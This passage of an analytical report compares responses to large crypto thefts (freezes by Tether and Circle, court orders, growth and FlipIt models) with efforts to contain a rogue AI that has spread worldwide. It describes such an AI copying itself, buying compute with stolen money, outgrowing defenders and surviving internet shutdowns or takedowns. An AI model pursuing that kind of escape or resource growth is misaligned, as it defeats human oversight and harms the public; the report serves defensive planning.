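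One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Each explosion's pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The effect on data centers is very uncertain, because a building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse about tenfold. The pulse could also cripple power grids that people need to survive and to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

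Another option is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Withdraw the routes.** Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network companies withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Many of the companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.
- **Disable the address book.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the organizations are American. Without these servers, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
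- **Cut the connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks connect to each other, along with key undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some of it.

All three would severely disrupt hospitals, banks and other essential services that depend on the internet. They could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but they would not remove copies already running, which people would then have to find without the internet.

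The remaining option is to use specialized AI against the rogue AI. One kind would copy itself onto machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more likely to work, partly because defenders could run them on entire data centers, while the rogue AI would have to take computing power from other people. But nobody has shown that they would work, and a tool strong enough to win might itself escape human control.

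Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may offer no effective solution once an AI has spread worldwide, which makes prevention and planning more important. The study is preliminary and covers an extreme case, so it provides little evidence about whether authorities could contain a smaller rogue AI. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, but thinks they would probably be better than nuclear explosions when defenders know where the AI is running.

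Local measures in other countries would need help from those countries' governments, which would want to know who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in shaping the international response was to establish who or what was behind the attack.

### When the loss lasts

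How long a takedown lasts depends mainly on how quickly the attacker can replace what it lost. The two waves of booter seizures were 142 days apart, and a typical booter that returned after the first wave was offline for 19 hours, less than 1 percent of that time. To keep it offline half the time, police would have had to seize it about every 38 hours.

If a rogue AI instead needed 90 days to replace a seized cluster of chips, takedowns 142 days apart would keep that cluster offline 63 percent of the time. Whether the AI could still grow would depend on what it gained between takedowns.

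Attackers can easily replace domains and rented servers, so losing them usually only causes a delay. The disruption is more likely to last if attackers also lose something they cannot quickly replace, such as experienced partners, customers' trust or scarce hardware. Arresting the operators can also make it last. Losing chips would set a rogue AI back permanently only if it could not get more, so chip sellers and cloud companies would have to recognize it under a new name and refuse to supply it.

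## Who must cooperate, who refuses and what freezing costs

Defenders have far more resources than a thief, but they are thousands of companies, volunteers and courts that don't answer to one another. Some can stop stolen money on their own, others need a vote, and a few could help but refuse to.

### Who can stop a stolen token

*Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that Binance, the world's largest exchange, had to turn to two other companies for help while hackers were emptying its wallets. Help is simplest to get from a stablecoin issuer, which can act without anyone else's agreement. Tether froze stolen USDT 23 minutes after a warning, without a vote or a hearing.

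Arbitrum spreads the decision over more people. Holders of its token elect the 12 members of its Security Council, and nine of them must approve an emergency action. Ether has no deny-list, so the council changes the network's software instead. It has done this to move stolen funds, without the thief's key, to an address nobody controls. The thief loses the money at once, but the owner gets it back only after a further decision to release it.

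On some networks, the validators (the operators whose machines check and record transactions) can similarly block an address. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the network's stake, the tokens that back their votes. Validators with slightly more than a third can therefore block an address by ignoring its transactions.

In May 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. Sui's validators blocked the thief's addresses, trapping about $162 million, or 73 percent. Most of the rest had already reached Ethereum, where Sui's validators have no power. About a week after the theft, a vote backed by roughly 91 percent of the stake approved a software update that moved the trapped coins without the thief's signature. Defenders stopped about the same share as issuers did with the stablecoins stolen from Binance, and they moved the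 money out of the thief's addresses much sooner.

Operators can also halt a whole network, or roll it back by restoring an earlier version of the ledger. Cronos's operators turned to powers of this kind in August 2026, after the theft from Tectonic, a lending service on the network. A halt stops everyone's payments, including the thief's. A rollback also erases honest transactions made since the theft, and it can't recover money that has left the network.

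Suppose a thief steals $10 million and sends $4 million of it to Ethereum through a bridge, a service that takes a deposit on one network and pays out on another. Rolling back the first network returns the full $10 million to the victim, but it also erases the thief's deposit with the bridge. The bridge has already paid out $4 million on Ethereum, so the thief keeps that money and the bridge bears the loss.

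A minority can also refuse such a change. In 2016 most of the Ethereum community adopted new software to undo the theft of about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund run by a program. Others kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still had the coins. Those coins were worth far less than the same number on the main network, so the majority had taken away most of the thief's gain without persuading everyone.

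### Why Circle did not freeze the Drift money

Drift is an exchange on the Solana network where traders bet on prices through contracts called derivatives. On April 1, 2026, hackers thought to be working for North Korea stole $285 million from Drift after posing as a trading firm and gaining its team's trust (Kubinec, 2026, *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*). They then converted the stolen tokens into Circle's USDC.

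The hackers moved about $232 million of USDC to Ethereum over the next six hours, in more than 100 transactions, according to The Defiant's *Circle's Impossible 230M USDC Choice*. They used Circle's own transfer service. On Ethereum they exchanged the USDC for ether, which Circle cannot freeze, and sent it through a mixer called Tornado Cash.

Circle seems to have had enough time to act. One security researcher, quoted by Unchained, found that the attacker held USDC in several wallets for one to three hours before converting it. In October, Circle froze USDC from Binance 59 minutes after the first theft there. At that speed, it might have frozen a large part of the Drift money.

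Circle argues that it should not decide by itself whether to freeze funds. According to its *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026), the company freezes USDC only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to, and this rule also protects ordinary holders from arbitrary or political interference. Circle agrees that the law is too slow. It has asked for a safe harbor that would protect companies from liability when they act quickly against theft. It also wants services like Drift to install circuit breakers, which stop activity automatically under set conditions.

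Lorenzo Valente, research director at the investment firm ARK Invest, made a fuller case for restraint, according to CryptoPotato's *Analyst Defends Circle's No-Freeze Stance on $280M Drift Hack Funds*. He argued that stolen tokens reach innocent traders within minutes, so an aggressive freeze may take those traders' money without a hearing or appeal. If issuers acted on their own judgment, wallets and exchanges might start doing so too. Institutions also use USDC partly because they trust Circle not to cancel their balances, he said.

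Valente also argued that the Drift attack was a gray area, closer to an aggressive trading strategy than plain theft. This is the weakest of the arguments, because Drift's account describes months of deception to get into its systems. The argument about innocent traders is much stronger, but it applies less to the first hour or so, when the attacker still held most of the money.

Critics say Circle has often been too passive. According to Gizmodo (2026), the blockchain investigator ZachXBT listed 15 cases since 2022, involving more than $420 million, in which Circle allegedly took minimal action. That total is an upper limit on what freezes could have saved, since thieves may have moved some of the money before anyone could have known.

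Drift investors have sued Circle for failing to act. In June 2026 Circle asked a Massachusetts federal court to dismiss a suit over the theft, arguing that inaction alone does not make it liable (Price, 2026, *Circle Says It's Not Liable To Crypto Users For Drift Hack*). The company could also be sued by people whose tokens it froze by mistake. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, has asked for a liability exemption (Inabinet, 2026, *Circle CEO Defends Much-Critiqued Response to Drift Hack*).

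Customers put little pressure on Circle to change. Tether offered Drift $127.5 million in loans and grants, and Drift agreed to switch to USDT when it reopened. But the supply of USDC on Solana fell only slightly the day after the announcement. Kubinec found that it was still about $8.1 billion, compared with $3 billion for USDT.

Circle acted much faster after the Binance theft. F-NEWS's *Nach dem Binance-Hack* reports that Circle later put the total it had frozen at about $1.1 billion and said it had coordinated the freeze with law enforcement. Police may have given Circle an order within the hour, or Circle may have applied its rule more loosely, coordinating with police without waiting for a legal order. In October it helped stop a much larger sum than the $232 million it had let through in April, using the same technical powers.

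### Services that refuse on principle

CoinJoin, which the Binance hackers have used to mix bitcoin, usually needs a coordinator, a server that assembles the shared transaction. Users tell the coordinator which coins they want to put in, so it could reject any on a list of stolen funds, even though it never controls the money. Kruw, who operates one coordinator, refuses to screen coins this way.

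Defenders of such refusals argue that a coordinator would have to rely on labels from tracing companies, which can be wrong. Once the coordinator could exclude thieves, governments could demand that it exclude dissidents or anyone else they disliked. Honest users have good reasons for privacy, because otherwise anyone they pay can look up how much bitcoin they hold. Defenders also point out that a thief can go elsewhere.

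The company behind the Wasabi wallet, zkSNACKs, started refusing some coins at its coordinator in 2022 and closed the service in 2024, after which Wasabi's users could choose other coordinators. This suggests that one coordinator's refusal to serve thieves does little if they have alternatives. But a thief can't replace a popular coordinator by starting a new one, because mixing works only with plenty of other people's coins.

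The operators of THORChain's machines can vote to pause trading on the coin-swapping service. After the Bybit theft, about 361,000 of the 499,000 stolen ether went through it, according to Bybit's chief executive. Some operators voted to stop ether trading, and others reversed the decision within minutes. One of the project's main developers left in protest.

Supporters of THORChain say that a neutral network should not choose its users, much as internet providers don't inspect every message. They also say a thief can create new addresses faster than dozens of independent operators can agree on which to block. These are serious objections to a blacklist, but the operators earn fees from every swap, including those by thieves, so they also profit from neutrality.

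THORChain halted trading within minutes when a thief stole from the network itself in 2026, so it can stop trading at least briefly. Its operators are more willing to accept the disruption when the stolen money is their own.

### Why returning money takes longer than freezing it

An issuer can freeze tokens on reasonable suspicion, because it can undo the freeze if the suspicion was wrong. Returning the tokens requires deciding who owns them, and a mistake there is much harder to correct. Binance, the government and traders who bought stolen tokens in good faith may all have claims.

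| Time since the Binance theft began | Step |
|---|---|
| 56 minutes | Tether freezes USDT |
| 59 minutes | Circle freezes USDC |
| 20 days | An Abu Dhabi court orders companies to keep their freezes in place |
| 33 days | World Liberty Financial moves $27.8 million, which Binance then receives |

On November 18, 2026, the court of Abu Dhabi Global Market, the financial center where Binance has its main hub, issued a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion against the unidentified thieves. It also ordered 18 companies, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, to keep stolen tokens frozen and not to lend, swap or mix them. CNA's *UAE court orders freeze on crypto tokens stolen from Binance wallets* reports that the court did not accuse these companies of wrongdoing. Tether was not one of the 18 companies and said it would work directly with Binance on reissuing the tokens.

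Most of the money known to be frozen was therefore already frozen before the court acted. The orders mainly help with recovering it. Binance said some issuers and exchanges need formal legal authority before they can release frozen assets, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026). The court also granted delivery-up orders, which require whoever holds stolen property to hand it over.

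The orders also come with a public list of about 26,000 wallet addresses, which Binance's lawyers update as they trace the money. An exchange in any country can check new deposits against it. The lawyers have to add addresses quickly because the launderers were at one point opening a new wallet every 30 seconds, a rate that would produce another 26,000 in about nine days.

The court let Binance notify unidentified holders by sending blockchain transactions to their addresses, with messages in English, Korean and Chinese. According to Coin Insider's *Abu Dhabi Court Authorizes Blockchain-Based Legal Notices*, such a notice does not stop anyone with the private key from moving bitcoin. The order makes it illegal for people within the court's jurisdiction to deal with the coins, but North Korean hackers are unlikely to obey it.

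The court scheduled a hearing for December 1 on whether to continue the order covering the assets Binance claims. Coin Insider reported that nobody had independently confirmed the outcome. World Liberty's $27.8 million transfer also took place on December 1, so the hearing may have allowed it, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

A US court may have to decide who owns some of the same money. Thompson (2026) reports in *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* that the Justice Department asked in November for permanent forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion in USDC. Forfeiture would give the US government legal ownership, and Binance would then depend on the government to return the money.

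### What freezing costs

On March 23, 2026, nine days before the Drift theft, Circle froze 16 wallets because of a sealed US civil case. It unfroze five of them after people in the crypto industry objected, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026). ZachXBT criticized these freezes too, which Valente considered inconsistent with demanding faster action on Drift. But a critic can reasonably want an issuer to act quickly on an obvious theft and carefully in a civil dispute.

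The March freezes also weaken Circle's claim that waiting for a legal order protects innocent owners. Those wallets were part of a court case, and Circle still had to reverse almost a third of the freezes. A court that hears only one side can make the same mistakes as a company, especially if the affected owners don't know about the case.

Freezes after the Binance theft also affected people other than the thieves. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, reports that the hackers did not own all of the targeted wallets. Coin Insider notes that an address on the Abu Dhabi list does not necessarily belong to the thieves. Someone who sold ether to a stranger for USDT that night could have received stolen tokens with no way of knowing.

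Freezing can do more harm when many people share a wallet, because blocking the whole pool to stop one thief could lock out thousands of other customers. Binance regularly moves its customers' deposits into a pooled wallet, according to the law firm Davis Polk's account of a Hong Kong case. The victim in that case obtained an injunction over cryptocurrency in such a wallet without the other side present, but the court later lifted it.

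Aave's pause after the Binance theft had a similar drawback. During a full pause, depositors in the affected market can't withdraw and borrowers can't repay. If prices fall in the meantime, borrowers can't add collateral and Aave can't sell what they have already put up, so a pause that lasts too long can cause losses.

Attackers also have reason to steal the power to freeze. An attacker who took over an issuer's administrator keys could freeze the money of the people trying to stop them. With a token like USD1, the administrator can move tokens without the holder's key, so the attacker could use a power meant for reversing sudden gains to take everyone's balance. Arbitrum's requirement of nine approvals makes a takeover harder but also slows legitimate responses.

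Someone can misuse a freeze without controlling it. In August 2022, after the United States sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash, an unknown person used it to send small amounts of ether to the addresses of well-known people. Some DeFi websites then blocked recipients who had done nothing wrong. A thief could do the same on a larger scale, leaving defenders to either freeze many innocent people's funds or stop trusting their own blocklists.

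Governments could also use the power to freeze funds against political opponents, and a private company might find it hard to refuse. Circle warned that "the power to freeze is also the power to chill", meaning people may avoid lawful activity if they fear losing their money.

Supporters of faster freezing reply that failing to freeze also harms people. The owners of five wallets lost access to their money in March and got it back, but the Drift hackers left with $232 million. A mistaken freeze is usually temporary, while the loss from a missed one is often permanent. This argument is strong for large, recent thefts, where the thief still has most of the money, and much weaker for small or old ones, where the tokens have probably changed hands many times.

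A short freeze that ended unless a court or the police extended it would address many objections from both sides. Brazil's Pix system already works roughly like this, since banks can hold a suspicious payment for 30 or 60 minutes. With a limit of 72 hours, for example, an owner whose funds were wrongly frozen would lose access for days instead of months, and the issuer would not have to judge who owned the money. The kind of safe harbor Circle wants could cover these short freezes while leaving companies liable for longer ones.

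### Whether one refusing service is enough

An issuer's refusal to freeze stolen stablecoins matters far more than a mixer's or swap service's refusal to block them. Tether can freeze stolen USDT even if every mixer and swap service is willing to take it. When Circle did not act on the Drift theft, nobody else could freeze the USDC.

Bitcoin has no issuer to freeze it, so a single service like Kruw's or THORChain is enough to keep defenders from trapping the coins completely. But one service has limited capacity. Over four days in November, the Binance hackers mixed roughly $34 million a day. At that pace, they would need about 70 days to mix the $2.35 billion that Elliptic still saw in their wallets. They would probably need longer to hide it well, especially if honest users left a mixer known for stolen money.

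The hackers would still have to sell the mixed bitcoin. An exchange can usually recognize coins from a CoinJoin even when it can't tell whose they were, and it can refuse the deposit or ask the customer to explain the coins. Each exchange that does this leaves the hackers with fewer buyers, who can demand a larger discount.

Such delays and discounts could remove much of the gain for a criminal who needs cash this month. North Korea spent months turning the Bybit money into cash, so a 70-day delay would probably not stop it from using most of what it kept.

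## Whether what attackers keep can outgrow the defenders

In simple growth models, a large theft puts attackers years ahead, and freezing part of the money shortens that lead surprisingly little. Defenders can undo the lead if they can keep removing a large enough share of the attackers' resources every month.

The model below is an illustration and not a forecast. Its growth rates and starting amounts are invented, while the size of the theft and the speed of the response come from the Binance case.

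### Why growth models make a jump permanent

Suppose attackers hold resources *R*, which grow at a rate *r*, and defenders hold *A*, which grow at a rate *a*. Both grow exponentially, so each side gains a constant percentage of whatever it already has. If they start with *R*₀ and *A*₀, the ratio between them after a time *t* is:

*R*/*A* = (*R*₀/*A*₀) × *e*^((*r* − *a*)*t*)

The attackers eventually catch up if *r* is larger than *a* and fall further behind if *r* is smaller. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption implies that a majority can keep *a* at least as high as *r*.

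A theft multiplies *R*₀ by a factor that stays constant over time. Growth models make jumps permanent in the sense that attackers who triple their resources overnight will still have three times as much in ten years as they otherwise would. If *r* is below *a*, the ratio still shrinks toward zero from its higher starting point, so a permanent jump doesn't mean the attackers win.

Suppose the attackers have $100 million growing by 5 percent a month, and the defenders have $1 trillion growing by 1 percent a month, both compounded continuously. The attackers catch up in 230 months, or about 19 years. If they steal $6.43 billion on the first night and keep all of it, they catch up in 126 months.

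### How much a fast freeze takes back

The share attackers keep depends on how quickly they convert stolen money into forms nobody can freeze, and how quickly defenders freeze what is left. Let *u* be the share that defenders could never freeze, such as bitcoin. The attackers convert the rest at a rate *c*, so after a response delay of *d* hours a fraction *e*^(−*cd*) of it is still freezable. The defenders then freeze this remaining money at a rate *f* while the attackers keep converting it. The two sides split it in proportion to their rates, so the defenders freeze *f*/(*c* + *f*) of it.

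Retained share = 1 − (1 − *u*) × *e*^(−*cd*) × *f*/(*c* + *f*)

According to Elliptic figures that Voice of America reported, stablecoins made up 54 percent of the Binance loss, so *u* is 46 percent. The hackers converted $786 million of about $3.47 billion in stablecoins, or 23 percent, before the freezes about an hour after the theft began. So *c* is about 0.26 per hour. If freezing is immediate once it starts, the last term equals 1 and the retained share is 58 percent. The true figure was 56 percent, because defenders also stopped a little of the money that the model counts as unfreezable.

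| Response delay | Retained share in the model |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| 10 minutes | 48% |
| 1 hour | 58% |
| 3 hours | 75% |
| 6 hours | 88% |
| 24 hours | More than 99% |

Even an instant response would have left the hackers with 46 percent. They would have kept 72 percent if defenders had started promptly, after an hour, but taken another two hours on average to freeze each dollar.

The model simplifies in several ways. The stablecoins left Binance 15 to 20 minutes after the first transfer, so the hackers had only about 40 minutes to convert them, which would put *c* nearer 0.4. But *c* would probably have fallen as the hackers ran out of buyers, so the estimates for long delays may be too high. The formula also leaves out their losses on hurried sales, and it treats *u* as fixed, although thieves could raise it by targeting wallets full of bitcoin.

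### Why taking back half buys little time

One way to measure a jump is to count how many times the attackers would have had to double their resources to get as far without it. If they start with *R*₀, steal *J* and keep a share *s* of it, they gain log₂(1 + *sJ*/*R*₀) doublings. In the invented example, a doubling takes about 14 months.

| Share of the $6.43 billion kept | Attackers' resources afterwards | Doublings gained | Months until they match the defenders |
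|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | $100 million | 0 | 230 |
| 1% | $164 million | 0.7 | 218 |
| 10% | $743 million | 2.9 | 180 |
| 56% | $3.7 billion | 5.2 | 140 |
| 100% | $6.53 billion | 6.0 | 126 |

Freezing $2.85 billion, the largest freeze of stolen crypto so far, sets these attackers back by less than one doubling, or 14 months, after the theft had saved them almost nine years. Halving what they keep never sets them back by more than one doubling, however many billions that is. To limit their gain to a single doubling, defenders would have to take back 98.4 percent of the stolen money, leaving no more than $100 million.

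Partial clawback does more against attackers who were already rich. A group that had $6.43 billion before the theft would double its money if it kept everything and gain 0.64 of a doubling if it kept 56 percent. Measured in doublings, the freeze would remove more than a third of that group's gain, compared with about a seventh for the group that started with $100 million. Partial clawback would therefore do less against a rogue AI, which would probably start small.

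With $3.7 billion, the attackers still have less than half a percent of what the defenders have, so the doublings can make the attackers look stronger than they are.

### Removing money every month

Defenders can freeze attackers' resources more than once. If defenders remove these resources at an attrition rate *h*, the resources grow at a net rate of *r* − *h*. They shrink relative to the defenders' resources whenever that net rate is below the defenders' growth rate *a*. In the example, this happens when *h* is above 4 percent a month.

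An attrition rate of 5 percent a month does as much damage in about 11 months as the one-time freeze did, and the losses continue after that. But that rate is only one percentage point above break-even, so starting from the 56 percent that the hackers kept, the ratio would take 30 years to return to its level before the theft. At 10 percent a month, it would take five years.

Defenders do sometimes remove gains repeatedly. The Paypers reports that Tether froze $344 million in USDT linked to Iran's central bank in April 2026 and another $130 million of Iran-linked USDT in July, bringing such freezes for the year to nearly $550 million.

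Removal has not stopped criminals' total crypto holdings from growing. According to Fortune (2025), Chainalysis found that criminals held nearly $15 billion on blockchains in 2025, 359 percent more than five years earlier. Their holdings grew by an average of about 2.5 percent a month, net of police seizures.

Crowdfund Insider's *On-Chain Balances Linked to Illicit Activities Now Exceed $75B* reports that Chainalysis says it has helped police seize more than $12.6 billion in total. If all those seizures took place within the same five years, they would average about $2.5 billion a year, or 17 percent of the 2025 balances. This is a very rough guide to *h*, because balances were smaller in earlier years and the seizures may go back further.

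Much of the growth in criminals' balances also came from rising prices. Bitcoin made up about 75 percent of what they held, and its price had risen a lot. Honest holders gained from the same rise, so criminals' holdings may not have grown relative to everyone else's.

### Thresholds that make a late response useless

Defenders can't reverse what attackers finish before the response arrives. The Binance hackers had converted $786 million within about an hour. Even if they had lost 26 percent on every sale, the rest would have been enough to rent 10,000 H100 chips for more than a year and a half at the prices Air and colleagues gave. If a rogue AI needed only that much computing power to do something irreversible, freezing the other $5.6 billion would not have stopped it.

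The attackers would still have to spend the money, which takes longer than converting it. The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026) reports that eight days after the theft, Elliptic thought only a "negligible amount" had become cash. About $470 million was neither frozen nor in known addresses, but falling prices could account for some or all of that. A cloud company could also cancel a rental contract after learning where the payment came from, so the threshold may be when the computing work finishes rather than when the attackers pay for it.

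There is another kind of threshold if defenders have a limited number of investigators and can remove only a fixed amount each month, however much the attackers hold. Suppose defenders can remove $50 million a month, and attackers' holdings grow 5 percent a month before removals. Attackers with $1 billion then gain exactly as much as they lose. If they start with less, their holdings shrink to nothing, and if they start with more, their holdings grow faster and faster.

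Without the theft, the attackers who started with $100 million would run out of money in about two months. With it, they need to keep 14 percent of the $6.43 billion to get past the threshold. If they keep 13 percent, they run out of money in 55 months, whereas if they keep 15 percent, they have about $2 billion by then. A small difference in the defenders' first response can therefore decide the outcome, which never happens in the model where attrition is a constant percentage.

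The share defenders must recover also depends on the size of the theft. After a $1.5 billion theft like Bybit's, the same attackers would have to keep 60 percent to reach $1 billion. Leaving them with even a fifth of the money from the Binance theft would be too much.

### FlipIt, a game of repeated takeover

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) presents the best-known theory of attackers and defenders repeatedly taking control from each other. It describes a game in which two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, which has a cost. Neither sees the other's moves, so players find out who was in control only when they move. A player's score is the fraction of time they are in control minus the average cost of their moves per unit of time.

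In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals and start at a random time. Suppose a company resets a password every month and an attacker steals it every four months. The theft comes halfway through the month on average, so the attacker has a working password for half a month out of every four, or an eighth of the time. In general, if the defender moves at rate *α*₀ and the attacker at an equal or lower rate *α*₁, the attacker has control for a fraction *α*₁/(2*α*₀) of the time.

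Van Dijk and colleagues then worked out the Nash equilibrium, the pair of rates at which neither player can do better by changing only its own. If moves cost both players the same, each has control half the time, and the cost of its moves equals the benefit of that control. If the defender's moves cost less, the equilibrium rates imply that the attacker has control for a fraction *k*₀/(2*k*₁) of the time, where *k*₀ is the cost of a defender's move and *k*₁ the cost of an attacker's. For example, if the defender's moves cost a tenth as much as the attacker's, the attacker has control 5 percent of the time.

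The defender can also make attacking unprofitable by resetting everything often enough. Suppose a break-in costs the attacker as much as 60 days of control is worth. If the defender resets more than once every 120 days, an attacker who can't see the resets gets less than 60 days of control per break-in on average and does better by giving up. This is worthwhile for the defender only if resets are cheap. Van Dijk and colleagues saw promise in virtual machines, simulated computers that owners can quickly replace with a clean copy.

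Regular resets work less well against an attacker who learns when the last one happened, because that attacker can strike right afterwards and have nearly the whole interval before the next reset. Resetting at random times removes this advantage.

FlipIt supports the idea that frequent, low-effort removal can achieve more than a single large response. But its basic rules favor the defender more than a real theft does. As *BG-FlipIn* (2025) notes, a player controls either the whole resource or none of it, so each successful move by the defender takes everything back. The attacker also can't use one takeover to make the next one easier. The game therefore fits a stolen password much better than stolen money, which defenders could only partly freeze in the Binance case.

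Some variants come closer to the cases in earlier sections. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest one in which the defender chooses between an easy patch and a laborious reinstallation, and only the reinstallation works against an attacker who used an unknown flaw. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes FlipThem, a game with several resources. In one version a player has to take all of them, and in another a single one is enough, much as an intruder may need only one surviving foothold.

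None of these versions includes growth. *FlipDyn* (Banik and Bopardikar, 2022) comes closer because its resource changes over time and the cost of taking it over depends on its current state. A game like this could represent a gain that becomes harder to take back the longer an attacker has it.

### What stolen money buys

Attackers usually have to accept less than full value for stolen money, but the growth model treats a stolen dollar as worth as much to them as one they earned. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Money Launderers Drive Global Ecosystem Worth $82bn* describes services where buyers knowingly purchase illicit crypto at 10 to 20 percent below the normal rate. That discount would cost the attackers $360 million to $720 million on the $3.6 billion that nobody froze after the Binance theft.

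Thieves also have to wait while stolen money is converted to cash. *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026) reports that an international team monitoring sanctions on North Korea found that all the Bybit money had become cash or hard currency by September 2025, about seven months after the theft. If stolen money earns nothing for seven months, attackers who normally grow by 5 percent a month lose half a doubling. If they also sell the money at a 20 percent discount, they lose another 0.3 of a doubling.

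Together, the wait and the discount reduced these attackers' gain by about as much as the Binance freeze did, but they would still be 4.4 doublings ahead. The estimate probably overstates the loss from waiting, because the Bybit hackers must have had some of their cash well before September.

The Bybit hackers apparently found buyers for all the coins they stole, even though tracing companies publicly followed most of them for months. This is also evidence against the hope that thieves will end up with coins nobody accepts.

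Owen and També report that launderers may buy stolen coins from the North Koreans before turning them into cash. A freeze after that sale hurts the launderers, but the thieves keep their payment. In July 2024 Tether froze money in a wallet of the Cambodian payments company Huione Pay, reportedly after the wallet received about $35 million linked to a theft from the exchange DMM. The North Koreans may already have been paid by then. Late freezes can still reduce future gains, because launderers who expect to lose money this way will offer thieves less.

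Cash is also less useful to a rogue AI than to a government. To grow, the AI would have to buy computing power, and relatively few companies sell that on a large scale. If those companies checked their customers well, the AI could have plenty of money and still be unable to grow.

### Why thefts may not compound

Exponential growth requires attackers to use what they have to get more, but much of the money from large thefts sits idle and doesn't fund further attacks. The money in the nine largest Ethereum wallets from the Binance theft had not moved by November 9, according to Voice of America. CryptoRank reports that hackers often leave their loot alone while they work out how to cash out. Idle coins can still gain or lose value, and CryptoRank reports that the dollar value of criminals' crypto fell sharply when prices collapsed in 2022.

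North Korea's thefts look more like a series of jumps than steady growth. It had stolen about $6.75 billion by the end of 2025, according to crypto.news. Its hackers stole 51 percent more in 2025 than in 2024, in fewer confirmed thefts. The Binance hackers then took nearly as much in one night as North Korea had in all the previous years. A theft like that depends on getting into a rich target, and a group with ten times as much money probably can't steal ten times as much.

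A sudden gain fades if attackers' growth doesn't compound. Suppose thieves keep $2 billion from new thefts every year, however rich they are, and lose their holdings to defenders at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year. Their holdings level off at $10 billion, where the losses equal the new money, and only 37 percent of any sudden gain is left after five years. Under these conditions, even modest losses are enough to undo the gain, while in the exponential model the loss rate has to exceed a minimum.

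A rogue AI is more likely than a human thief to grow exponentially, because in METR's threat model it spends money on computing power to run more copies of itself, which then earn more money. But it could run short of machines or victims. Ånestrand expects a population of rogue AIs to reach "saturation", where such bottlenecks and shutdown efforts make further growth difficult. In that scenario, the population doubles more than three times in the few months to early 2027, but does not double again by the middle of that year.

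A ceiling of this kind also makes the advantage from a sudden gain less permanent. An AI that steals a fortune reaches the ceiling sooner, but one that grows gradually gets there too if nobody stops it. The early lead still matters if the AI can use it to cross a threshold before others catch up.

### How well defenders hold up under attack

The model also assumes that an attack doesn't slow the defenders down. The Binance case supports this for their finances. The theft took about 4.4 percent of the exchange's holdings, according to The Block's *Security Incident Response and Market Resilience*, and the company covered it without borrowing. Falling prices had cut the value of Binance's reserves by about twice as much in a single day in late 2025. After the theft, the value of orders close to the market price in its main bitcoin futures market fell from $113 million to $71 million within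 hours, but had fully recovered four days later.

Smaller victims have done much worse. The exchange Mt. Gox lost most of its bitcoin and shut down, and another exchange, WazirX, lost almost half its reserves. One failed exchange makes little difference to defenders' total resources, but a series of failures could remove companies that others depend on to freeze money.

Defenders may find it harder to maintain the attrition rate *h* than their wealth, because removing stolen resources takes skilled people. In the Pix simulation, a team of analysts half the usual size could not review most of the suspicious payments in time. Attackers who used AI agents to carry out many thefts at once could overload investigators in the same way, which would lower *h* when defenders needed it to be higher.

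Defenders could use AI to handle more cases, but attackers can also use it to lower their costs. In FlipIt, the outcome depends on the cost of a defender's move relative to an attacker's. If AI lowers the cost of break-ins while every reset still waits for a person, a defender's move could cost twice as much as an attacker's. The defender would then be in control only a quarter of the time at equilibrium.
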